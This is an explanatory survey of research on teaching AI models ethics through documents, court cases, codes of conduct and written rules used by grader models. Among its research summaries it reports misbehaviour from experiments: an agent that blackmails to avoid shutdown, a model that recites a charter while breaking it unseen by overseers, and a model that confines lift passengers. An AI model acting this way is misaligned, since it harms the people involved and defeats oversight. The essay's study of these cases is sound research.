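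A racial difference in such a test would not prove that the judges were prejudiced. Many opinions concern crimes, so any group that the police arrest more often will appear more often near words like "assault". A model trained on the opinions would learn the association regardless of its cause, and might apply it to a tenant or a job applicant who had never been involved in a court case.

Removing offensive language would not solve the problem, because a court can treat a group unfairly in formal legal prose, as the Supreme Court did in *Dred Scott*. A filter for insults could leave most of that prose in place.

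### Training on documents about principles

A sentence encoder can only reveal associations, but a modern language model gives advice and operates software, so researchers can test whether training it on documents about principles changes what it does. They usually add the documents during midtraining, a stage that continues pretraining on selected text before the model learns to hold conversations. Another model writes most of the documents. The experiments of 2026 used a company's constitution, stories about AI systems and an invented charter, so their results apply to real law only by analogy.

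The most favourable result comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. In one test, a model working as an agent learns that its operators plan to shut it down and discovers an affair that it could use for blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after the training. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, so the model had applied something it learned to a new situation. The improvement also persisted through reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmless behaviour.

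The same information worked less well as questions and answers than as documents. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models get used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, whereas chat examples might teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on statutes and codes, which are already documents.

The researchers also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without absorbing it. Their experimental models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. This is somewhat reassuring, but training on more documents could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", so they had not fully taken on the character in the documents. The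 company ran these tests on its own models, and the researchers say the tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

OpenAI got much less encouraging results when it repeated an experiment by Tice, Radmard and colleagues. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they had trained smaller models on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. On their multiple-choice tests, models trained on the good examples chose the better action about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those trained on the bad examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used a model similar to the company's o4-mini and 230,000 documents of each kind, or about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

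The expected difference appeared, though smaller, on the multiple-choice questions, which closely resembled the documents. On most conversational tests, the two kinds of document gave similar results, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as models given no extra documents. When the models acted as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference on average, and on one benchmark the model trained on documents about misbehaviour did better. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents made the subject of good behaviour more prominent to the models, and that this mattered more than which behaviour the documents described.

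If that explanation is right, detailed accounts of crimes in legal corpora may do less harm than one would fear, but a model may also gain less from the court's condemnation of them. *Alignment Pretraining* found that data introduced later in training changed behaviour more. A developer might therefore put current statutes near the end of training so that they outweigh repealed ones, although these experiments did not test that.

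In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented the closest analogue to a professional code, a charter for clerks who assign trading crews to voyages. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage and has completed fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. The charter never mentions price. Because it is fictional, a model cannot have learned it during ordinary pretraining.

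The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest, so these examples did not show whether the clerk was following the charter or choosing by price. Because of the documents, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time when it later had to choose between the charter's crew and a cheaper one.

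Then the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, so that the clerk broke the charter by choosing a cheaper crew. Conformance fell from 90 to 13 per cent. In conversation the model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as much as before, so an overseer who only asked about its principles would have missed the change. Similarly, a model trained on a professional code might keep quoting the confidentiality clause while breaking it if a few later examples rewarded it for sharing a client's data because users liked the answer.

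Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a smaller model that answered without writing out its reasoning, training on the ambiguous assignments left only an 8-point difference between the version trained on the charter and one that was not. Both usually chose the cheaper crew. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether those models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

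These results do not flatly contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's later training rewarded the kind of conduct that the documents described, while OpenAI's did not address such conduct, and the 164 altered examples opposed it. Most plausibly, documents about principles help when the rest of training supports them and are easy to override when it does not. But the three teams also used different models and documents, so other explanations are possible.

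The charter experiment also tested whether a model would follow clauses that its fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. All seven clauses appeared in the midtraining documents, but the fine-tuning examples required applying only five. For the other two, midtraining raised conformance from 19 to 53 per cent in the larger model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter one. Many of the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying those two clauses. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions of clerks obeying the clauses.

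The problem was probably not specific to morality, because a second experiment found something similar with the rules of an invented programming language, such as ending every line with two semicolons. As the models were fine-tuned on some of these rules, they followed the undemonstrated ones less often. Most of the experiments ran only once per condition, and the researchers acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about training on statutes and codes, which mostly state rules without showing anyone following them.

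Prohibitions may be a particular difficulty because laws and codes contain so many of them. Baines and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that models can fail to learn negations from their training documents. A model that absorbed "engineers shall not reveal data" mainly as an association between engineers and revealing data would have learned almost the opposite of the rule.

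Explanations may help a model learn ethics from legal text. In a separate experiment with chat transcripts, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining an unethical shortcut. Misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. If that carries over to raw legal text, a model should learn more from a court's explanation of why it refused to enforce an unfair contract than from the statute it applied.

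## Learning from decided cases

Under the NSPE code, engineers must work only in the areas of their competence. This rule alone doesn't determine whether an engineer who designs road bridges may sign the plans for a footbridge. When a court or an ethics board decides a case, it applies the general words of a rule like this to the facts of something that happened. A learning system can use the outcome as a label, and the reasons given for the decision usually identify the facts that mattered.

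A single case can be ambiguous without the reasons for the decision. Suppose a board finds that an engineer acted wrongly when she signed a drainage plan that was outside her field, late at night, as a favour to a friend. From the facts and the outcome, a machine could infer a rule against working outside one's field, against signing plans when tired, or against doing favours for friends. One sentence explaining the decision could rule out two of these. Without that explanation, the machine needs other cases in which the three facts don't all occur together.

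### Programs that compared cases

In the 1990s, researchers wrote programs that compared cases by explicit steps. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley described one of them, Truth-Teller, in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995). The program lists the relevant similarities and differences between two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It classifies reasons as principled or altruistic, compares their strength, and qualifies them by people's roles and how serious the consequences could be.

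For example, a physician might want to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient, and a reader might want to hide her opinion of a friend's novel. Both want to spare someone distress. But the physician has a professional duty to inform, and the patient may need the diagnosis to decide about treatment, so a comparison of the two cases would find much stronger reasons for telling the patient. Five professional ethicists scored Truth-Teller's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. A comparison can be good even when experts disagree about what the person should do.

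McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006), McLaren explained that such programs can't simply deduce answers from principles, because the principles are too abstract for formal logic and philosophers have never agreed on which ethical theory is best. SIROCCO instead defined each principle through cases in which an engineering board had applied it, so the duty to hold public safety paramount, for example, was in effect defined by a list of situations.

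To use SIROCCO, someone described a new dilemma in the program's formal vocabulary. The program then retrieved past cases with similar facts, along with the principles that might apply. This could help with the unsafe balcony, where the confidentiality clause makes sense only alongside the duty to notify someone of danger. If the board had discussed the two duties together in an earlier case, retrieving that case would bring up both. But the user's description still influenced the results a good deal, because a fact she left out could not affect the search.

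SIROCCO left the decision to its user. Rauch (2025) points out in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* that its designers meant it to assist people. Programs with any kind of built-in ethics remained rare for a long time. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases, followed up related work, and found 48 systems that met their criteria.

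### Learning a rule with exceptions

A program can also use cases to write the detailed rules that a code lacks. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi applied this idea to customer service in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*. In their sample code, a company promises "accurate" correspondence that is easy to understand, but managers can't write down in advance what that requires in every conversation. In the proposed method, someone judges individual exchanges as ethical or unethical, and a program searches for a rule that fits the judgements.

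In one exchange, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. The researchers regard this as dishonest because the employee is using a sensitive slogan to win a sale. Their example has five answers, three unethical and two acceptable, but four of the five are only placeholders. The program has two facts about each answer: whether it contains a sensitive slogan and whether it is relevant.

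The learning algorithm, XHAIL, first lists the conclusions it has to explain, which are that three particular answers are unethical. For each one, it collects the known facts that could serve as conditions. It then replaces the names of the answers with a variable, V, and removes any conditions it can do without. The result was:

unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)

In words, an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and the program cannot show that the slogan is relevant. This kind of "not" allows for exceptions. If a manager adds the fact that the customer had asked about pollution, and the program can conclude from this that the slogan was relevant, the program withdraws its verdict. The format suits codes of conduct because many of their rules have exceptions.

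However, the five examples don't show that both conditions are needed. All three unethical answers are irrelevant and contain a sensitive slogan, while the two acceptable answers have neither feature. A rule that classified every answer with a sensitive slogan as unethical would fit the examples just as well, although it would also reject an honest reply to a question about pollution. The examples don't include a relevant answer with a sensitive slogan, judged by a manager.

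A manager can at least read the learned rule and notice this, which is an advantage over the adjustable numbers inside a language model. But before the program could learn anything, people had to decide whether a slogan was "sensitive" and an answer "relevant", and those decisions involved most of the moral judgement.

### Precedents for language models

A language model can compare cases written in ordinary prose, so nobody has to choose the relevant facts in advance. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a collection of cases to complement the written principles that developers use to grade a model's answers. Each case is a request that someone might make to an AI system, with a verdict on which kind of reply would be appropriate.

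They demonstrated the process on legal advice, starting with 33 cases, many from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to follow. Twenty legal experts then met in six workshops to discuss whether an AI system should reply to such requests with a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific facts or a follow-up question. For the game company, the experts thought the choice depended on where it operated, whether minors played its games, what data it collected, what its terms of service contained and what its advertisers did with the data.

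Next, GPT-4 wrote variations of a case along one of these dimensions. In three variations, advertisers collect no data, collect it but keep it to themselves, or collect it and share it with the company. Members of the public would then rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of reply was, and correct any badly written cases.

Variations like these would show which facts matter, which the customer-service examples did not. If changing only one fact changes the verdict, that fact must matter. The process also divides the work sensibly, since lawyers are more likely than a crowd to know that the players' age is important. But the crowd gives the final verdicts, so they have no more public authority than Delphi's labels did. The verdicts also cover only what an AI system should tell the company, not whether the company should be selling the data.

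In *Case Law Grounding*, two members of the team, Chen and Zhang (2023), also tested whether precedents improve decisions. They used social media posts on which people had already made decisions. For each new post, an embedding model retrieved the 15 most similar past posts. A person or GPT-4 then marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable, and the decisions on the precedents determined the new decision. In the comparison condition, the person or model read written guidelines instead and decided directly.

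One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit forums, and the correct answer was whatever the forum's moderators had done. The other was to rate posts for toxicity from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the rounded average rating from one of two groups of people who had often seen toxic posts, those who had been targets of them and those who had not. The human part of the study used 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

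| Whose decisions the method had to match | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderators of r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but some of them rest on little data. For r/Coronavirus, the human result comes from a single batch of ten comments. The comparison also favoured precedents, because the past decisions came from the same moderators or raters as the correct answers. Both groups of toxicity raters had the same written guidelines, so the guidelines could not reflect differences between them. "Accurate" here means consistent with what people had decided before, whether or not those decisions were fair.

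Precedents seem to have helped because they were binding. After reviewing them, participants also gave their own decision, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made with guidelines, so reading similar cases apparently did little for people's judgement there. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat guidelines by 20 points and binding precedents did not help significantly. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's tolerance of ambiguous posts might explain the difference.

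More recent work has returned to engineering ethics. Rauch built ProEthica, which uses language models to find relevant opinions of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, and reported encouraging preliminary tests but gave no figures. In *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026), the language model also does much of the translation that SIROCCO's users had to do themselves. It breaks a written case into nine kinds of component, such as roles, obligations, actions and constraints, and a person checks the result. The system found more than 130 components in one opinion and linked the case to 23 similar precedents.

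Some opinions that such a search finds are out of date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. A system that retrieves precedents by similarity alone could easily return one.

### Which similarity counts

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and language models face the same basic problem. A judge looks for patterns in past decisions and extends them to a new case, while a model finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt. Several extensions may fit the past decisions or the training data equally well. Caputo compares training on written principles with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret law in light of its underlying principles. He compares alignment by example with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's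 account of law as reasoning by analogy.

Sunstein argues that judges can often agree that a new case resembles an old one without agreeing on a general theory of why the old decision was right. This would suit developers who, like Delphi's team, want to avoid choosing a moral theory themselves.

Caputo notes that precedent has special force because judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Ordinary training data doesn't bind a model this way, because later training can override it. Chen and Zhang's procedure is closer to what courts do, since the selected precedents determine the result.

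Analogy also needs some way to tell which similarities matter. In Case 24-2, the opinion that Rauch and Weber use as their example, the board considered an engineer's use of AI. Their analysis describes an engineer who lacked competence with AI and used it without verifying the output. Now suppose we change one fact at a time:

- The engineer still knows little about AI, but hires a specialist who checks the entire design before she signs it.
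- The engineer does not use AI at all. A junior colleague prepares the design, and she signs it without checking.

A search based on wording would probably rank the version with the specialist as more similar to Case 24-2, because both describe an engineer using AI. But if the fault in that case was signing unverified work, the version with the junior colleague is the better match. NSPE's code offers some support for either reading. It forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence or plans not prepared under their direction and control, and neither prohibition mentions AI.

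The facts of Case 24-2 cannot settle this, because its engineer both lacked competence and failed to verify the work. The board's reasons might settle it, as might a later opinion about an engineer with only one of these failings. In court, each side's lawyer would argue for the similarity that helped her client, and the losing side could often appeal. In Chen and Zhang's method, a person or model classifies each precedent as applicable or not but does not have to explain why, so the output doesn't show which similarity was decisive.

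Someone who can choose the analogy can often choose the answer, and this has long worried people. From the 14th to the 17th century, theologians and lawyers used casuistry, a form of moral reasoning from particular cases. According to Feng and colleagues, modern scholars rejected it partly because people could use it to manipulate, although some ethicists now want to revive it. Caputo accepts that when precedents support several results, judges turn to considerations such as justice, policy or principle. A machine that learns from cases will also need a way to choose between results, and examples alone may not provide one.

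### Reading the reasons

If a judge's reasons show which similarities between cases matter, a machine would benefit from recognising what kind of reasoning the judge used. In *Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions*, Mainali, Meier and colleagues tried to sort judges' arguments into consequentialist ones, based on an act's results, and deontological ones, based on whether the act respects a duty or rule. A consequentialist judge might permit someone to break a contract if everyone ended up better off, while a deontological judge might object that people have a duty to keep their promises.

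The researchers cut 14 philosophy articles of the first kind and 11 of the second into 100 pieces per kind, and trained a simple classifier on some of the pieces. It learned which words and short phrases were typical of each kind, and correctly classified over 90 per cent of the pieces they had held back. But those pieces came from the same few articles as the training pieces, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising an article's subject or style. The researchers did remove some clues of this sort, such as the word "fetus".

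The researchers then applied the classifier to opinions of the US circuit courts from 1883 to 2013. The paragraphs it most confidently classified as deontological included one about customs duties, which are taxes. Its most confident consequentialist examples included an argument about the meaning of "code" in a patent and another about employees' job codes. The classifier had learned vocabulary more than reasoning. Richard Posner, whom the researchers expected to be consequentialist, was not among the highest-scoring judges they listed.

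Scores for consequentialist reasoning also jumped in the 1930s. Mainali and colleagues suggest that the Depression, or a movement that saw law as a means to an end, may have changed how judges thought. They also suggest that courts may have begun deciding more cases under statutes, which would make words like "code" and "rule" more common. Given the customs duties, the shift to statutes seems at least as likely an explanation. The researchers warn against reading too much into the results.

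A current language model is unlikely to mistake a tax for a moral obligation, so it could probably do this task much better. It would still have to deal with court opinions that contain no moral argument. A judge who writes that an insurer has a duty to defend its customer may only be reporting what the policy and earlier cases require.

### Which disputes reach a decision

Even a machine that interpreted every court opinion correctly would be learning from an unusual sample of human conduct, because most people who follow a rule never end up in court and many who break it settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a well-known model of this selection in 1984.

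In an invented example, a tenant sues her landlord for $10,000, and a trial would cost each side $2,000. The tenant thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so a trial is worth 0.8 × $10,000 − $2,000 = $6,000 to her. The landlord puts her chance at 70 per cent, so he expects a trial to cost him 0.7 × $10,000 + $2,000 = $9,000. Both would do better to settle for any amount between $6,000 and $9,000. With these stakes and costs, a settlement can suit both sides unless the tenant's estimate of her chances is more than 40 percentage points above the landlord's.

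Such large disagreements are unlikely when the facts are clear and the law is settled. Trials therefore tend to involve disputes that either side could plausibly win. In the simplest version of Priest and Klein's model, claimants' success rate at trial approaches 50%, whether the underlying rule is strict or lenient.

Frequencies in case law are a poor guide to ordinary life. Suppose 10,000 landlords end tenancies in a year and 150 of them break the notice rule. Almost all the resulting disputes settle, and courts decide 20, of which tenants win 10. Landlords are then in the wrong in half the decided cases, although only 1.5 per cent of those who ended tenancies broke the rule. If a model trained on these decisions advised tenants, it might greatly overestimate how likely it is that a landlord has acted illegally.

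The same selection is also useful, because disputes near the boundary of a rule are the most informative about where the boundary lies. A model would learn little from thousands of landlords who gave the right notice. So case law may be a good source for learning what a rule means in hard cases, but not for learning how people normally behave. NSPE's opinions probably have a similar bias, since people are more likely to ask an ethics board about a situation that puzzles them.

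Disciplinary records are selective in a different way, because someone has to discover the misconduct and decide to pursue it. In *Canary in the Mine*, Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) studied 387 disciplinary decisions about engineers in Quebec from 2010 to 2024. They used a language model to extract the articles of the professional code that each engineer had violated. They checked 77 decisions by hand and found that the model had missed no violations but had added a few that were not there.

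The number of violations found in decided cases varies greatly over time. Decisions finding that engineers violated the article on the dignity and integrity of the profession rose from 7 in 2010–2014 to 55 in 2015–2019, then fell to 11 in 2020–2024. A change in what investigators pursued, or delayed action on an older scandal, seems a more likely explanation than a rapid collapse and recovery in engineers' integrity. Models trained on decisions from only one of these periods would learn very different patterns of misconduct depending on the period.

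Rarely cited violations are just as hard to interpret. The articles on professional secrecy account for only 10 citations in the whole period, compared with 93 for a single article on integrity towards clients. Quebec's engineers may seldom breach confidentiality, or the breaches may go unnoticed. A client whose soil measurements have reached a rival may never find out, and then there is no complaint and no decision. A model that used frequency as a measure of importance would give confidentiality very little weight.

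A dataset of guilty findings also contains no examples of acceptable conduct, so a model could score perfectly on it by condemning everything. A developer could add ordinary cases that nobody disputed, but no court or board has judged those cases, so the labels would have to come from somewhere else.

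## Using written rules to grade and revise a model's answers

A grader with a written rule can judge any answer, including answers about situations that no court or ethics board has considered, whereas decided cases cover only conduct that somebody disputed. If the grader is a language model, it can judge hundreds of thousands of answers. Anthropic trained an assistant this way in 2022, using a short list of written principles and a few worked examples instead of human labels to identify harmful answers.

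### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained on people's ratings only to be helpful, so it went along with many harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.

The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random, asked the model to criticise its own answer using that principle, and then asked it to rewrite the answer. In one example, the model wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal, and its rewritten answer advised against doing so. The researchers repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

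A later revision can remove what earlier ones included. In one example, the model was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Its first three revisions all mentioned that stealing was against the law. In the fourth critique, the model wrote that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and its final revision said only that stealing is wrong and can hurt people. With a different sequence of principles, the final revision might still have mentioned the law.

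In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. One principle favours whatever a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The researchers recorded how probable the feedback model considered each choice, and used these probabilities to train a preference model, which is a reward model that gives any answer a score. The usual loss for training one, written for a grader that gives probabilities, is:

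L = −[p · ln σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) + (1 − p) · ln σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))]

- x is the user's prompt, and A and B are the two answers.
- r(x, A) is the score that the preference model gives to answer A.
- p is the probability, according to the feedback model, that A fits the principle better.
- σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, using σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).
- ln is the natural logarithm, and L is the penalty that training tries to reduce.

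Suppose the feedback model gives a probability, p, of 80 per cent that A is better. If the preference model scores the answers equally, the penalty is 0.69. The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when A scores 1.39 points more than B, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. If p were 1, the penalty would keep falling as the gap widened, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. This may help explain why Bai and colleagues got much better results from probabilities than from all-or-nothing labels. When they had the feedback model write out its reasoning first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 100 per cent. They therefore kept them between 40 and 60 per cent, which limits the ideal gap to 0.41.

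The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the preference model grades the assistant's responses. The preference model was also trained on about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, so that the assistant would not learn to be safe by being unhelpful.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than models trained on people's harm labels, and it hardly ever gave evasive answers. This success was partly due to the workers' instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. Some models that were trained too much became overly harsh, and others added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

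It is less clear how much the wording of the principles contributed. Using more principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without a critique. These results suggest that the model had already learned fairly well what people consider harmful, and that the principles mostly prompted it to apply what it had learned. The wording had some influence, since rewriting principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to improve the assistant's tone.

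The loss also reveals a limitation of using law in this way, because the principle affects p but doesn't appear in r. After training, the preference model can give an answer a low score without any record of which principle the answer violated, whereas a person who loses in court can usually find out which law she broke. Anichkov and colleagues similarly note that the feedback model returns a preference between two answers, not a verdict about a named rule.

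### Turning a declaration of rights into grading instructions

The 2022 principles were ad hoc, as the researchers acknowledged. Anthropic's 2023 constitution borrowed some of its principles from older texts, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The declaration is a 1948 resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, not itself a binding treaty, and terms of service are a private contract, so neither is a statute.

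The borrowing changed the texts considerably. Articles 4 and 5 of the declaration forbid slavery, torture and degrading treatment. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) restates 56 of the constitution's principles as rules, and the matching rule requires a response to "discourage and oppose" these things. The declaration protects people from what others might do to them, whereas the rule governs what a chatbot writes and applies to every answer, whether or not anyone has mentioned torture. Other rules, which prohibit "unlawful" content and the disclosure of other people's confidential information, read like terms of service.

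The principles were originally worded as comparisons. For example, one had the grader choose the response that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. This is easy to apply when one answer insults an ethnic group, but much less useful when both answers explain how to repair a bicycle. Methods of this kind don't check whether a principle applies before using it, as He and colleagues point out.

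A developer can also skip this conversion and show the model actual legislation.

### Revising answers against a penal code

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) used 14 articles of the French Penal Code in place of a constitution. They chose five themes, then picked the relevant articles by hand and translated them into English. Six articles cover fraud, five cover violence, and one each covers discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, and abuse of a vulnerable person.

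A classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first assigns the user's prompt to one or more themes. The model under test answers without guidance, then receives the articles for those themes. It must assess whether its answer could lead to a violation of any of them, "even minimally", and then rewrite the answer. One round is enough because the model sees all the relevant articles at once. In a check of 278 prompts against human labels, the classifier found at least 95 per cent of the prompts belonging to each theme.

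The researchers tested three models on 1,000 prompts written to get around safety training. For comparison, they ran four rounds of critique and revision with principles from the 2022 version of Constitutional AI. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-5 labeled harmful.

| Model | Original answers | Revised with principles | Revised with penal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
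| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm overall but ranked the methods in the same order. The penal code version took less than half the time because it needed one round instead of four.

These results show that the whole procedure works well on such prompts, but not that the law made the difference. The two methods also used different instructions for the revision. The penal code version's instructions banned anything that could encourage harmful, unethical or illegal acts, even in fiction, and asked for an empathetic tone. Many prompts that get around safety training present a harmful request as a story or a game, so the ban on harmful fiction alone could account for some of the gain. The classifier may account for more, because it identified the topic of each prompt, such as fraud, for the penal code version,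 while the other version drew its principles at random.

A fairer test would keep the revision instructions the same and change only the text that accompanies them. The model would revise one group of answers using the relevant articles, another using only the name of the theme, and a third using articles from the wrong theme. If all three groups did equally well, the content of the penal code would have made no difference. Delage and colleagues recognise that the theme's name might be enough. They say preliminary evidence favours the full articles, especially for weaker models, but they give no figures.

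The judges are another reason for caution. The Gemini judge tended to reward answers that cited the law, so a revision could look safer because it named a legal article. The researchers also told the judges to mark down answers that had become substantially less relevant. But for every model and both judges, the score meant to include usefulness is exactly 100 per cent minus the share of harmful answers. Usefulness therefore seems not to have affected the results, and a method that made answers safe by making them vague might have scored just as well.

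The models received the articles while answering, but their weights did not change. The revised answers could serve as training data, as such answers did in Constitutional AI, but the researchers left that for later work.

The method checks whether a rule is relevant before applying it, but its five themes leave gaps. For example, prompts about assisted murder fell outside all of them. This gap comes from how Delage and colleagues selected the 14 articles, whether or not a penal code is a complete guide to ethics.

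Even a relevant article can be hard to apply. Article 226-13 punishes the disclosure of confidential information by someone entrusted with it through a position, profession or temporary assignment. Suppose a user wants help writing a post about her neighbour's illness, which she overheard him discussing. Nobody entrusted her with the information, so on a strict reading the article doesn't cover her. A grader who thinks the article exists to protect people's secrets would probably still object to the post.

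### How two graders can read one rule differently

He and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside. After 16 imaginary hours, with one of them in tears, it still refused to let them out. The law's wording allowed GPT-4 to treat infection as the harm that mattered most, although imprisonment is harmful too.

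Some disagreement between verdicts is unrelated to what the rules mean. Anichkov and colleagues cite an experiment by Weng and colleagues (2026) in which three identical runs of the same judge disagreed on between 0.7 and 6.8 per cent of pairs of verdicts. Moving a policy's exceptions from the clauses to a section at the top, without changing their content, altered up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond that background variation. A grader may also ignore the clause and follow its own habits. Even a careful and perfectly repeatable grader would still have to interpret the clause's wording.

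Lawyers have two broad approaches to interpreting a rule. Under textualism, they follow the ordinary meaning of its words, and under purposivism, they consider what problem it was meant to solve. Kolt and colleagues list both as options for AI developers. The choice can reverse which answer a grader prefers, as with the rule about opposing slavery and torture.

Suppose a student asks how slave auctions worked in ancient Rome. Answer A explains how dealers displayed people on a platform, with signs describing their origins and defects, and how buyers inspected them, but it doesn't comment on the morality. Answer B has two sentences of history followed by a paragraph condemning slavery.

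| | Reading by the letter | Reading by the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader asks | Does the answer discourage and oppose slavery? | Does the answer help anyone to be cruel, or make cruelty seem acceptable? |
| Answer A | No, it only describes slavery | No, and it teaches the student a good deal |
| Answer B | Yes, explicitly | No, but it teaches the student very little |
| Preferred answer | B | A |

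Both readings are reasonable. If the letter grader is 80 per cent sure of B and the purpose grader 80 per cent sure of A, their values of p are 0.2 and 0.8. A preference model trained equally on both would do best by treating p as 0.5, which means giving the answers the same score. It would do the same if every grader had thought the answers equally good, so the scores would not show that the graders disagreed. The assistant would get no guidance on whether to inform the student or lecture her.

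### Borrowing the canons of interpretation

To measure how common such disagreements are, He and colleagues asked five open language models whether answers in real conversations between people and a chatbot complied with each of the 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about a rule that an answer must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, failing to agree in 94 per cent of cases. This is unsurprising, because most ordinary answers, such as a recipe, have no reason to mention that right and so break the rule if it is read literally. The models disagreed about the rule on torture and slavery in only 24 per cent of cases.

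To measure the size of a disagreement, the researchers used entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of graders who gave verdict y, either "complies" or "does not comply", and Σ sums over the two verdicts. D is 0 if all five graders agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. The equality rule's average of 0.81 is therefore close to the maximum possible disagreement among five graders.

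Courts narrow such disagreements with canons of interpretation, conventions for reading legal texts. The researchers turned ten canons, plus the letter and purpose approaches, into instructions for the graders. Under the negative implication canon, readers assume that a list is complete and that anything missing from it was left out on purpose. Surplus meaning requires every word to be read as adding something, and harmonisation requires the parts of a text to be read as compatible.

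They tested these instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The table shows the average entropy.

| The answer must… | No instruction | Letter | Purpose | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
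| Clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (purpose or harmonisation) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonisation) |

Giving all the graders the same instruction for reading the rules usually made them agree more, but no instruction was best for every rule. Reading the rule on human control literally reduced disagreement, while reading it for its purpose slightly increased it. Reading for purpose worked better for the rule on assumptions about the user. A developer would therefore have to choose a method for each rule, and would be tempted to choose whichever gave the preferred result. Critics have long made the same complaint about judges, so Caputo's comparison of models to judges applies to this fault too.
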